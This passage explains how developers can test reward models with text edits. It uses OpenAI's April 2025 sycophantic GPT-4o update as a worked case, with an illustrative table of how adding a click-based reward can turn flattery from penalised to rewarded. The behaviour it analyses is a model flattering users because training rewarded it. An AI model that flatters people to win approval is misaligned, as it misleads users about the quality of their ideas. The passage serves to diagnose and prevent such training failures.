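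Text edits remain useful as the policy changes if the developer repeats them on its new responses. For hedging, this means deleting hedges from answers written at a later checkpoint, or inserting them once the policy has stopped using them. These edits would show whether the reward model still penalises hedges in the kind of text the policy now writes, but not why the policy had changed, because a feature with no effect on the reward can still become more common alongside a rewarded one.

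### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was that changes including a new click-based reward had weakened its primary reward signal. Such a change can encourage flattery even if the primary reward model itself stays exactly the same. Suppose it scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, while the click-based reward scores it 2 points above:

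| Weight of primary reward | Weight of clicks | Effect of flattery on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 |

These numbers are invented, but they show what a developer would miss by testing only the primary reward model. A text edit that adds flattery would change that model's score by −1 in both rows, although training would discourage flattery in one and encourage it in the other. The developer therefore has to test the total reward, with the same weights as in training.

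OpenAI's account is evidence that the people with access to the training data considered the reward mixture a cause of the flattery. But it includes no controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The withdrawal doesn't isolate the cause either, because it reversed the whole update at once. The account also omits the reward scores needed to check whether steering or text edits could have predicted the change.
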